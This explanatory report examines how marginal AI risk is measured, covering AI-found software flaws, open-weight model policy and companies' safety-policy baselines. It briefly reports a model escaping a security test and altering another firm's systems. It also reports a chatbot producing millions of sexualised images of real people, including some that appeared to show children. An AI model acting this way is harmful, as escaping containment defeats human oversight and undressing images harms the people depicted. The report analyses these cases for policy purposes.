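Murray and colleagues acknowledge that a model predicting much more damage is in doubt if the real figures show no increase. Nobody can total the damage for 2026 until the year ends, but counts of software flaws are already available. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that by 13 November the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries for the year in the CVE catalogue, a public list that gives each known flaw a number. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI.

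VulnCheck also found that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed at about 1.4%. That may sound reassuring, but a constant share of a doubled total is a doubled number:

- 2025: 48,150 × 1.4% = about 670 exploited flaws
- 2026, to mid-November: 97,664 × 1.4% = about 1,370 exploited flaws

Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks exploited flaws, deliberately never divides the number of exploited flaws by the number recorded. More organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which increases the number of recorded flaws but not the number that attackers exploit. If this alone explained the doubling in recorded flaws, the exploited share should have fallen to about 0.7%. It stayed the same, so the number of exploited flaws probably rose, unless the companies that list them also became better at noticing them.

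Even a real doubling of exploited flaws would not mean twice as much harm, because a flaw counts once whether attackers use it against one victim or ten thousand. Attackers may also be switching from old flaws to new ones, which raises the number of exploited flaws but may not raise the number of victims. The gangs in the ransomware scenario already had more vulnerable firms than their members had time to attack, partly because about 10% of devices may still lack a fix four months after it comes out.

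Harm can fall while the number of known exploited flaws rises. If AI finds a flaw that spies have secretly used for years, the catalogue gains an exploited flaw, but the spies lose a way in once people install the fix. Abdullahi (2026), in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, argues that companies deciding what to fix need to know which flaws attackers are exploiting, which of their own systems are exposed and how badly an attack would hurt the business. Estimating marginal risk requires much the same information, added up over all the victims.

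Flaws that researchers find with AI do not seem especially dangerous so far. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that attackers had exploited only about 1% of them by July. By November, VulnCheck had traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic and knew of two that attackers had exploited. At the usual rate of 1.4%, there would have been about six, and chance alone would produce two or fewer only about 5% of the time. Perhaps developers fixed many of these flaws before attackers heard of them. But the figures cover only reported flaws, and criminals have no reason to report the ones they find with AI.

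### Net uplift

Murray and colleagues leave better defences out of their estimates because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. Potential victims care more about net uplift, the gain to attackers minus the gain to defenders. Defenders can use AI to find flaws in their own software, write fixes and spot intruders.

If defenders' AI in the ransomware scenario only affects the chance that an attack succeeds, they would have to cut that chance from 11% to about 4.3% to bring the damage back from $258 million to $102 million. Restoring the original 6.4% wouldn't be enough, because there are now more gangs, each making more attempts and doing more damage when it succeeds. At 5%, each attack would be less likely to succeed than before AI existed, but total damage would still be about $118 million.

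Finding a flaw helps defenders only if someone fixes it and users install the fix. The best public evidence on this comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to let companies and open-source projects search important software with its Mythos model. Anthropic also reports some flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public ledger of them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) criticises the results. Of 37,966 findings, Anthropic had marked only 217 as fixed by early November.

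That comparison is harsher than it should be. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) points out that the larger number counts candidates, most of which no outside reviewer had checked. The share fixed depends heavily on which total one uses:

| Total on 2 November 2026 | Number | 217 fixes as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 37,966 | 0.6% |
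| Candidates that outside reviewers confirmed | 6,009 | 3.6% |
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 | 4.3% |

By the end of November, the number of confirmed fixes had reached 629, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). That is about 12% of the reported flaws. Some of the jump may come from Anthropic updating its records, since developers probably didn't work that much faster in November than in the previous two months. In *Glasswing* (2026), Cornelißen adds that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and fix quietly. He thinks VulnCheck is partly right and partly misreads the figures.

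The trend supports VulnCheck's main complaint better than the totals do. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 26,153 findings and 202 fixes as of early September. Over the next two months, Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Outside reviewers checked only about 1,400 more candidates between late August and early November, so reviewers were falling behind the AI even before any report reached a maintainer.

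Many maintainers are volunteers, and bad reports waste their time. Outside reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they checked. But VulnCheck notes that the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from another Anthropic scanning tool did not describe vulnerabilities. VulnCheck also counted 1,654 duplicates, almost eight times the number of fixes at that point.

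A flaw may also become more dangerous while it waits for a fix, because someone else can find it. Researchers usually report a flaw privately and give the developer time to fix it before they publish the details. In November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut that period from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in 2027. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, reports that the reason is that AI makes others more likely to find the same flaw.

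Rediscovery can have a large effect. If attackers have a 5% chance each month of finding a flaw for themselves, they have a 14% chance of finding it within three months. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20%, the three-month chance rises to 49%, so a long period of secrecy protects users much less than it used to. But if the developer can't fix the flaw by a shorter deadline, publication reveals it to every attacker at once. Whether the new deadline reduces harm will depend mostly on whether it makes developers work faster.

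### New attacks or more of the old ones

Finding out how criminals use AI is harder than counting flaws. Murray and colleagues considered reports of AI incidents too scarce for reliable statistics in 2025. One study they cite used data from Google and drew on more than 12,000 real cases in which attackers used or tried to use AI. It sorted the cases into seven familiar kinds of attack, including fraudulent messages, malicious software and attempts to overload a website. This suggests that AI has mostly led to more attacks of existing kinds, though sorting cases into familiar categories is a poor way to detect new ones.

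In July 2026, a VulnCheck researcher said that AI was, for the time being, more useful for finding flaws than for exploiting them, Poireault reported. AI has also increased the amount of public exploit code, which shows how to take advantage of a flaw. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that VulnCheck's staff reviewed more than 17,800 examples and write-ups by mid-August, about 40% faster than in 2025. But fake exploits written by AI had become common for well-known flaws, and entries were usually rejected because they contained no exploit code. Measuring attackers' abilities by the volume of such material would therefore overestimate them.

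AI may also make attackers faster. The security company Rapid7 found that 71% of exploitation begins within a week of a flaw's disclosure (Pogorelec, October 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Rapid7 also describes attackers using AI to target exposed systems. But British agencies wrote in 2023 that criminals could usually get an exploit within a week of a fix's release. Attackers were therefore fast before the current models existed, and the 71% would be evidence of uplift only if the figure had been lower then.

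Others expect AI to enable unprecedented attacks. Experts told Murray and colleagues that AI agents might carry out attacks themselves, for example by attacking self-driving cars with AI worms, which are programs that spread from one system to another. Murray and colleagues thought such attacks would probably be a small part of the risk in the following 12 months. Their method is badly suited to testing that view because they chose scenarios partly for being common in the past.

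An intermediate possibility is that AI lets existing criminals attack bigger or better-defended targets. Murray and colleagues looked for this by comparing small and large targets. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the estimated number of gangs attacking small firms but hardly changed the number attacking large ones. For power, water and similar services, the estimates showed more attackers moving to large facilities, but successful attacks still rose less there than at small ones.

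If a kind of attack really is new, its baseline is zero, so all of its harm is marginal and the increase can be given only as an absolute figure, not as a ratio. If AI made possible a new attack on power stations that succeeded once every five years and did $200 million of damage each time, the marginal risk would be $40 million a year. That is about a quarter of what the AI of late 2025 added to the single, familiar ransomware scenario. A new attack could still matter more if it had even a small chance of causing a disaster, and Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably underestimates rare, extreme losses.

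## AI models whose weights are published

A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can monitor how customers use it and cut off those who misuse it. It loses that control when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, because anyone can then download them, run the model in private, remove its safeguards and share copies. People who want to restrict such releases worry about this. Their opponents reply that criminals could already get the same help from a search engine or another model. The marginal-uplift test entered AI policy largely through this argument.

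### How the argument began

OpenAI was worried about its language model GPT-2, so it published the model in stages in 2019, from the smallest version in February to the largest in November. It found no evidence of misuse during that time. In August 2022 Stability AI published an image generator, Stable Diffusion. Users easily bypassed its filters against sexual images. Meta tried to limit the weights of its LLaMA language models to researchers in early 2023, but somebody leaked them, and two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive to complain. That October President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights.

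While officials worked on the report, 25 researchers proposed a method for judging those risks. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) adapted it from the way computer-security specialists analyse threats. Some of the researchers had an interest in the outcome because they worked for Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, which publish or distribute open models and software. But the method can also count against openness, as it did in one of the paper's examples.

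An analyst who follows it takes six steps:

1. **Threat identification.** Name the kind of misuse, how people would carry it out, who they are and what resources they have.
2. **Existing risk.** Establish how much of this harm people already do without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** Describe what already limits the harm, such as spam filters or criminal law, and how well it works.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** Show what open models add, given those risks and defences. The comparison can be with older technology or with closed models, but the analyst has to check how well a closed model's safeguards really work.
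5. **Ease of defence.** Work out how defenders could respond to the added risk, perhaps with the same models.
6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** State what the conclusion depends on, such as how fast models improve or how attackers adapt.

An analyst who skips the steps about defences can badly overestimate the added harm. Suppose scammers send a million fraudulent emails a month and filters stop 99.9% of them, so 1,000 get through. If an open model then lets the scammers send ten million, the same filters let 10,000 through. But if email companies improve their filters to stop 99.99%, the number falls back to 1,000. A researcher who measured only how many emails the model could write would report a tenfold increase in the threat, even though no more emails were reaching victims than before.

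### What the evidence showed in 2024

Kapoor and colleagues picked one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked it against the six steps. Only one study covered all six steps.

| Kind of misuse | Main gap in the study |
|---|---|
| Personalised email scams | Whether the emails would get past existing filters |
| Cyberattacks | How common such attacks already were, and whether the internet or closed models gave the same help |
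| Disinformation | What it costs to spread false content, and whether it works |
| Biological weapons | What an attacker could learn from the internet alone |
| Voice-cloning scams | How open models compare with closed ones and with other technology |
| Fake intimate images | How open models compare with closed ones and with photo-editing software |
| Child sexual abuse material | None |

The count of six out of seven is weaker evidence than it seems, because the papers were hand-picked and some did not set out to measure marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues note that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. A lack of evidence that a risk is large also does not show that it is small.

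The result still raised the question of who has to supply the missing evidence. In March 2024 many of the same researchers wrote to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency preparing Biden's report. In the letter, published by the university AI institute Stanford HAI (2024), they urged the agency to put marginal risk first. They wrote that anyone who claimed open models posed unique risks "must show how open models differ" from search engines, Wikipedia, closed models and other sources of help. Under that rule, a developer can publish until somebody proves uplift. Under Anthropic's rule for biology, by contrast, the company keeps its safeguards until it can rule out uplift.

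Researchers have since learned much more about what AI models can do, but less about what publishing the weights adds. In biology, Kapoor and colleagues could cite only the two small studies by RAND and OpenAI. Later trials found a large gain in written work but no clear gain in the laboratory.

Kapoor and colleagues' judgement on software flaws has held up less well. They rated the marginal risk of people using open models to find flaws automatically as low, because attackers had long had other tools and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. In 2026 the number of newly recorded flaws more than doubled, probably because of AI. They had also assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Anthropic tried to give defenders that advantage in Project Glasswing by keeping its model from the public. A developer who publishes weights can't do this,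 because attackers can download the model on the same day.

Some newer evidence has the same gap that Kapoor and colleagues criticized. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how a Chinese open-weight model, with its safeguards removed, answered when Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked it how to make a dangerous virus. This confirms that people can remove the safeguards, but not that the answer was correct or that it went beyond what Yoon could have found with a search engine.

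### Fake intimate images of real people

Kapoor and colleagues found the clearest marginal risk in people's use of image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. The makers are mostly individuals or online groups, and their victims include celebrities, classmates and coworkers.

People were already making sexualised images of others without their consent before today's image models existed. They had used Photoshop for years, and face-swapping software made it easier in the 2010s. By 2020, one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Defences were weak. Social media platforms could remove images, and a nonprofit called StopNCII coordinated the removal of known ones, but nobody could withdraw the software because it had already spread to too many computers.

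Open image models then changed several things at once, as the table shows. The entries for photo-editing software and open models come mainly from NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), the report that Biden had ordered.

| | Photo-editing software | Deepfake tools before 2022 | Open image models and apps built on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill needed for a realistic image | Considerable | Little, with a ready-made bot | Little, once somebody has adapted the model |
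| Cost to the maker | A lot of time | Low | Little or nothing |
| Scale | A few images per maker | Over 100,000 from one bot | Tens of millions of visitors to sites offering such images |

Most of the added harm probably comes from more people trying. A teenager with Photoshop could have made a fake nude picture of a classmate in 2015, but he would have had to learn how and then spend hours on it, and few did. The number of possible victims also grew, because an ordinary photograph was now enough, and many victims had never shared a nude picture with anyone.

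In early 2024, the comparison with closed models also suggested that open image generators add to harm. A company that hosts an image generator can refuse requests for nude pictures of real people, but users of an open model can remove such limits. Kapoor and colleagues cited several incidents in which people had used open models to do real harm. They also saw no easy defence. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so trying to stop their spread is generally hopeless, although governments and platforms can still act against versions adapted to make such pictures. People could also go on misusing the old models even if every future one were safe.

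Kapoor and colleagues relied on news reports and investigations. There was no controlled experiment, and nobody had counted victims before and after 2022. The case is still convincing, because the harm had already happened and investigators could often tell which models had been used. David Thiel and colleagues did have a baseline in their study of child sexual abuse material. In 2023, less than 1% of the material on the forums they examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, and most of that came from the Stable Diffusion family of models. Even a share that small can do serious harm, because investigators have to work out which pictures show a real child in danger.

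### When hosted services do the same

The comparison soon became less favorable to closed models. In early 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across the internet, and NTIA noted that their makers had used a closed model.

A much larger case followed around New Year 2026, when users of the social network X found that its chatbot, Grok, would undress people in photographs on request. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The group counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised, and some of the adults may have consented or not existed, so the number of victims of fake nudes was much lower. Even if only one image in 30 was comparable to those from the Telegram bot, Grok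 matched the bot's known output in those 11 days.

If a popular hosted service makes such images for anyone who asks, an open model adds little by comparison, so its marginal risk falls while the total harm rises. But X restricted the feature in January after governments protested. Once a hosted service has working limits, open models again add risk because they can make images that the service won't. A developer who justified an open release by pointing to Grok would have relied on a baseline that lasted a few weeks, while the weights would have stayed in circulation.

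Lawmakers have mostly targeted the images and the people who spread them. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. Britain has gone further and made it a crime to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, even if nobody publishes it.

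These laws apply whether someone made the image with an open model, a hosted chatbot or Photoshop, so a court doesn't need to measure marginal risk. They also fit the advice in the letter to NTIA that the best place to intervene may be "downstream of model weights". But a victim has to know about an image before she can ask for its removal, and many images circulate in private or encrypted groups that no platform checks.

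### How the US government applied the test

NTIA received 332 comments on open weights and published its report in July 2024. It took over the idea of marginal risk from Kapoor and colleagues, applied it to benefits as well, and turned it into three conditions. A risk or benefit counts as marginal only if:

- it is greater with published weights than with closed ones;
- it is greater than with other technology, such as search engines, or with AI models too small or weak for the report's definition; and
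- it comes from future models, over and above those whose weights are already public.

The last condition follows from the report's purpose. Officials were deciding whether to restrict releases, and no restriction could recall weights that people had already downloaded. The condition also has a danger, since each new model can look harmless compared with the last one. NTIA tried to guard against this by adding that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another.

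The condition about smaller models relied on size, which was a poor guide to the harm from fake intimate images and child abuse material. Biden's order concerned models with at least tens of billions of parameters, and NTIA used 10 billion as the cut-off. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which people used to make both kinds of material, has 860 million. NTIA discussed these harms at length and concluded that open models had increased marginal risk, but a restriction on models above the cut-off would not have covered the models responsible.

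NTIA found too little evidence to reach a decision on anything else. It recommended that the government not restrict open weights for now, but collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act if a model crossed them. It admitted that the government lacked the staff and expertise to do this for many of the risks.

NTIA also identified a problem with waiting for evidence. Researchers mostly study models after their release, so they may prove a model dangerous only when its weights are already public. NTIA's best answer was to monitor closed models. It expected open models to match their abilities within months or years, so testing a closed model today gives some warning about later open models. Officials would need to measure that lag and finish their work before open models caught up.

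### US policy in late 2026

Trump rescinded Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and in June 2026 he signed his own. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, describe the new order as the start of a voluntary framework for government access to advanced models before release. The White House showed the framework to the leading companies on 4 August, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). It covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that officials might add open models later. The government had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

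The government therefore reviews models that a developer could withdraw, but not those whose weights have been published and can't be recalled. One reason to start with closed models is that they tend to reach new abilities first, so they can serve as the early warning that NTIA had in mind. But a warning about one company's model does little good if another company can publish a similar one without review.

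MacCarthy cites the example of Meta, whose closed model Muse Spark 1.1 escaped from a security test through a contractor's mistake and altered another firm's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, which would apparently exempt it from the review. MacCarthy wants the same review for open and closed models, and a ban on any that fail.

Officials worry more about open models from China. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported in November that they were considering a rule requiring American companies to disclose publicly when they use such models. Airbnb, for instance, runs its customer-service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, as of October the government had not put any Chinese developer of open models on its trade blacklist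 for allegedly copying American models.

Chinese models are also the basis for the main substitution argument against restricting American ones. A writer for Just Security argues that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would probably not slow China and would send the world's users to Chinese models instead. This is the same argument that exporters make about foreign availability, and the same criteria apply. Anyone can copy Chinese open models, so unlike Huawei's chips, they are available in unlimited quantity. The argument is weakest on quality, because an American company that published a model well ahead of the best Chinese open model would add an ability that users could not yet get elsewhere.

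MacCarthy doubts that a ban would be as useless as its critics say, and compares their argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Most people get weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. A determined criminal would still find a copy, but many casual users would not bother. A ban could therefore prevent many fake images, which casual users make, but it would do much less against a foreign intelligence service.

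### A mistake that nobody can recall

In 2025, Raman and colleagues at Berkeley made the most serious objection to using the test for open weights. They accept that comparisons with existing tools are useful, but point out that a company can't withdraw published weights if the comparison turns out to be wrong, whereas it can quickly withdraw a closed model.

A company can quickly switch off a closed model for every user, but no government order could do the same to a model on thousands of private computers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that in June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone until 1 July.

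A mistaken test result can lead to more harm when a model's weights are published, because the company cannot withdraw them. In an invented example, a company's tests suggest that its new model adds no harm, but there is a 10% chance that the tests are wrong and the model adds $200 million of harm a year. If the company hosts the model, notices the problem and withdraws it after six months, the expected harm is $10 million. If it publishes the weights and people misuse them for five years, the expected harm is $100 million, ten times as much.

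Raman and colleagues therefore want a wider margin of safety for open models. A company might tolerate a closed model that is nearly as capable as a human expert in a dangerous field, but they suggest a limit about halfway to that level for open weights. They also advise setting some limits as though the model had no safeguards, since users can remove them. The same caution should apply to interpreting trial results. In the laboratory study of novices, the combined estimate for all tasks was a 1.4-fold improvement with AI, but the top of the range was 2.6-fold. A company could reasonably act on the central estimate for a model it can withdraw, but the top of the range is a safer guide for open weights because it can't withdraw them.

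Some releases of weights are harder to reverse than others. Small image models run on a phone, so nobody can stop their use, but the largest language models need data-centre hardware, and a cloud company can refuse to host them. The harm may also decline while the weights remain available, as defenders fix the flaws that a model can find. Closed models cannot always be fully withdrawn either, because weights can leak, as LLaMA's did, and competitors can train their own models on a closed model's answers, a practice called distillation. These factors reduce the difference between open and closed releases but do not eliminate it.

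### The benefits that the test leaves out

The main reply to Raman and colleagues is that open models also have benefits, which cannot be withdrawn either. NTIA concluded that access to weights lets universities, nonprofits and individuals do safety research that would otherwise happen only inside a few companies. Researchers have used open models to study how AI systems work internally, to test ways of marking AI-written text, and to find attacks that also work on closed models. They can also repeat each other's experiments, which is difficult when a company retires the model they used.

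Open models also help people who can't send their data to an AI company. A hospital can run one on its own machines, and a security team can use one to look for intruders without showing its network traffic to an outsider. Open models also help competition. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and anyone who downloaded the weights avoided that expense. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Microsoft (2026) says open weights give Americans more control over the technology they depend on, though Microsoft also rents out the computers that many people use to run these models.

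Kapoor and colleagues concede that their six steps give no way to weigh such benefits against the risks. In the invented example, publishing the weights adds $90 million of expected harm compared with hosting the model. If publishing also brings $30 million a year in extra benefits for five years, the benefits total $150 million, which exceeds the added harm, so the company should publish. But if the chance that the company's tests are wrong is above about 17%, the added harm exceeds the benefits and the company should not publish.

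Supporters of openness must meet the standard of evidence they set for their critics. A benefit is marginal only if people could not get it from a closed model, and the evidence for such benefits is also thin. Kapoor and colleagues call the size of the economic benefits "largely undocumented" and note that some research needs the training data, which many developers of open models keep secret. NTIA adds that many developers do their most effective work on cyber defence internally.

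Some of the benefits don't require publication. NTIA describes arrangements where a developer gives the weights to approved researchers first and to wider groups later. OpenAI did a simpler version of this with GPT-2. Such an arrangement would preserve part of the safety research and leave time to find mistakes. It would do little for a start-up or hospital without approval, and the LLaMA leak shows how it can fail.

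## What AI companies and AI laws compare a new model with

A company that keeps its model's weights private still has to judge whether releasing the model would add to harm, and the result depends heavily on what it compares the model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two main baselines. A pre-AI baseline is what people could do before modern AI systems, for example with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline also includes what people can do with the riskiest AI models already available.

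Suppose 5% of people can do some dangerous task without AI, 20% can do it with the best model on the market, and 22% can do it with a new model. The new model adds 17 percentage points to the pre-AI baseline, which measures how much it helps, and 2 points to the post-AI baseline, which measures how much its release would change. Anthropic's biology trial in April 2026 allowed both comparisons, because one group had only the internet and another had an older Claude model. But AI companies' safety policies did not consistently specify which baseline they used.

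### Ten small steps

A post-AI baseline moves with every release. The table shows what happens if each new model is 10% riskier than the last.

| Release | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the starting point |
|---|---|---|
| First | +10% | +10% |
| Third | +10% | +33% |
| Fifth | +10% | +61% |
| Tenth | +10% | +159% |

The tenth model is about 2.6 times as risky as the original baseline, although every release passed as a small step. A company that kept that baseline and allowed a 25% increase would have stopped at the third release.

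The steps can also come from different companies. If five companies each release two of the ten models, no company's steps add up to more than 21%, so each can honestly say it changed little.

A limit on each release also favours companies that release often. If each model can be at most 10% riskier than the last, a model that is 21% riskier fails. But the company can first release an intermediate version that is 10% riskier, then the full model, which is only 10% riskier than the intermediate one. Both pass, and the public ends up with the same model. A limit on the total increase per year would treat the two routes alike.

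The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called this problem "risk creep" in 2025, but it also saw problems with a fixed baseline. A company that kept to 2023 standards could fall behind less careful rivals. The world also changes for reasons unrelated to AI, so a comparison with 2023 could include dangers the model did not cause. The Forum's members include the companies that would have to meet a fixed standard, so they have an interest in the first objection. The second is easier to address because researchers can use today's world without AI as the baseline. Laboratory trials do roughly this when the control group can use today's internet but not chatbots.

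*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that companies state which baseline they use and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. A company that compares its model only with the latest competing model doesn't track the combined risk, so it can't tell when that risk has become unacceptable.

### What the companies' policies allow

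Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London, examined these policies in October 2025. Of the thirteen organisations that had published one, at least six referred to competitors' models, explicitly or by implication. Anthropic and OpenAI had clauses about what they might do if a rival was careless. Microsoft mentioned models with published weights, and Amazon compared its models with "existing tools", which might include other companies' AI.

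| Policy | What the company compares its model with | What the comparison can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | A rival that passes a danger threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Rivals' abilities and safeguards | Anthropic can use the comparison to justify going ahead, but has to explain it |
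| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival's highly capable model without comparable safeguards | OpenAI could "adjust accordingly" its own safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Publicly available models with weaker security | Google DeepMind may lower its security level |
| Meta, February 2025 | Everything else, including other models | A model is "critical" only if the harm "would not occur without this particular model" |

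Anthropic has changed its approach the most. Its first policy, in 2023, let it loosen restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. An October 2024 update greatly broadened this exception. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the promise behind these policies to pause development if Anthropic could not establish adequate safeguards before its models reached the next level of danger.

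In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It no longer contains the earlier policy's unconditional promise or the clause about careless rivals, which was an exception to that promise.

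In place of that promise, Anthropic accepted rules about how it uses the marginal-uplift test. If it thinks that AI is creating a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly because its own contribution is small, it has to publish four things:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its rivals;
- how much the comparison influenced its decision;
- what benefits come from going ahead;
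- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve any decision in which the comparison plays a major part. The company also promises to acknowledge when its models pose a large absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small. These rules make it harder for the company to use a favorable comparison to hide a large risk, but they don't limit how much risk it can take.

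The policy also commits Anthropic to more caution in two situations that depend on its rivals. Both promises cover "highly capable" models, which could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that case, it will match their safeguards or delay. Neither promise applies when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is when a rule is most needed. In cases the promises don't cover, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

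OpenAI's clause has more conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, and that it had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". The clause, which Williams and colleagues reproduce, requires OpenAI to first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. OpenAI must also judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

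The last condition may achieve little. If another company's safeguards stop half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95%, OpenAI could weaken its own until they stop only 51% and still be more protective. It would then answer 49% of dangerous requests instead of 5%. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

The wording of OpenAI's framework may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying it in September, when *Path to Astra* announced the first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity and said that the model needed stronger safeguards.

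Google DeepMind's policy has moved in the opposite direction from Anthropic's. In February 2025, the company wrote that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted similar measures. It had removed that line by September, when Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) introduced the third version. But the company kept the provision on security and still described some safeguards as having little social value unless the whole industry adopts them.

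### Compared with the past, or with a world without AI

Anthropic uses a fixed baseline for its higher threshold on biological and chemical weapons. The threshold concerns work that would "otherwise" require a world-leading specialist, and Anthropic suggests that "otherwise" means a world where the best AI models are those of 2023. A rival's release therefore can't affect whether a new Claude model crosses the threshold, only what Anthropic decides to do once it has.

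Anthropic's threshold for research on AI itself uses a different comparison. One way to reach it is for AI progress to run at twice its earlier pace, probably because AI is doing much of the work. Progress must be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.

The second comparison can miss a lot of uplift. Suppose AI systems used to improve ninefold a year, and without help from AI the pace would now have slowed to threefold. If AI keeps the pace at ninefold, one year brings as much progress as two years would without its help, because 3 × 3 = 9. By the marginal-uplift test, AI has doubled the rate of progress. But the trend has not changed, and Anthropic specified in July that it would not count such a case, because the threshold is meant to catch progress that feeds on itself and keeps accelerating,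 and a steady trend may continue without accelerating.

That reason makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway progress, but it makes the threshold a poor measure of how much AI contributes to research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the filing is about the company's research as a whole and the earlier statement is about a single model.

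### When a rival's model makes safeguards pointless

In its old policy, Anthropic justified the clause about rivals by saying that its own addition to the risk would be "small" if somebody else had already released an equally dangerous model without protection. OpenAI says that such a release limits how much its own safeguards can achieve. Both companies are making the foreign-availability argument, with a rival company in place of a foreign supplier.

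Safeguards also cost money, so a company is unlikely to be neutral about whether they are worth the expense. According to Constantin, OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power it needs. Williams and colleagues note, however, that none of the policies gives competition as a reason.

A company can honestly use this argument only if it can establish that the rival's model is as capable as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. All three are hard to establish. In 2025 Anthropic could not even determine whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for stronger safeguards. Companies also keep some safeguards secret, so a rival's model may be better protected than it looks. If a company is 80% sure of each point, and the uncertainties are independent, it is only 51% sure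 of all three.

For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions that have to hold before a company can match a careless rival without adding to the risk:

1. Bad actors know about the rival's riskier model.
2. They can easily switch to it.
3. They gain nothing by using the two models together.

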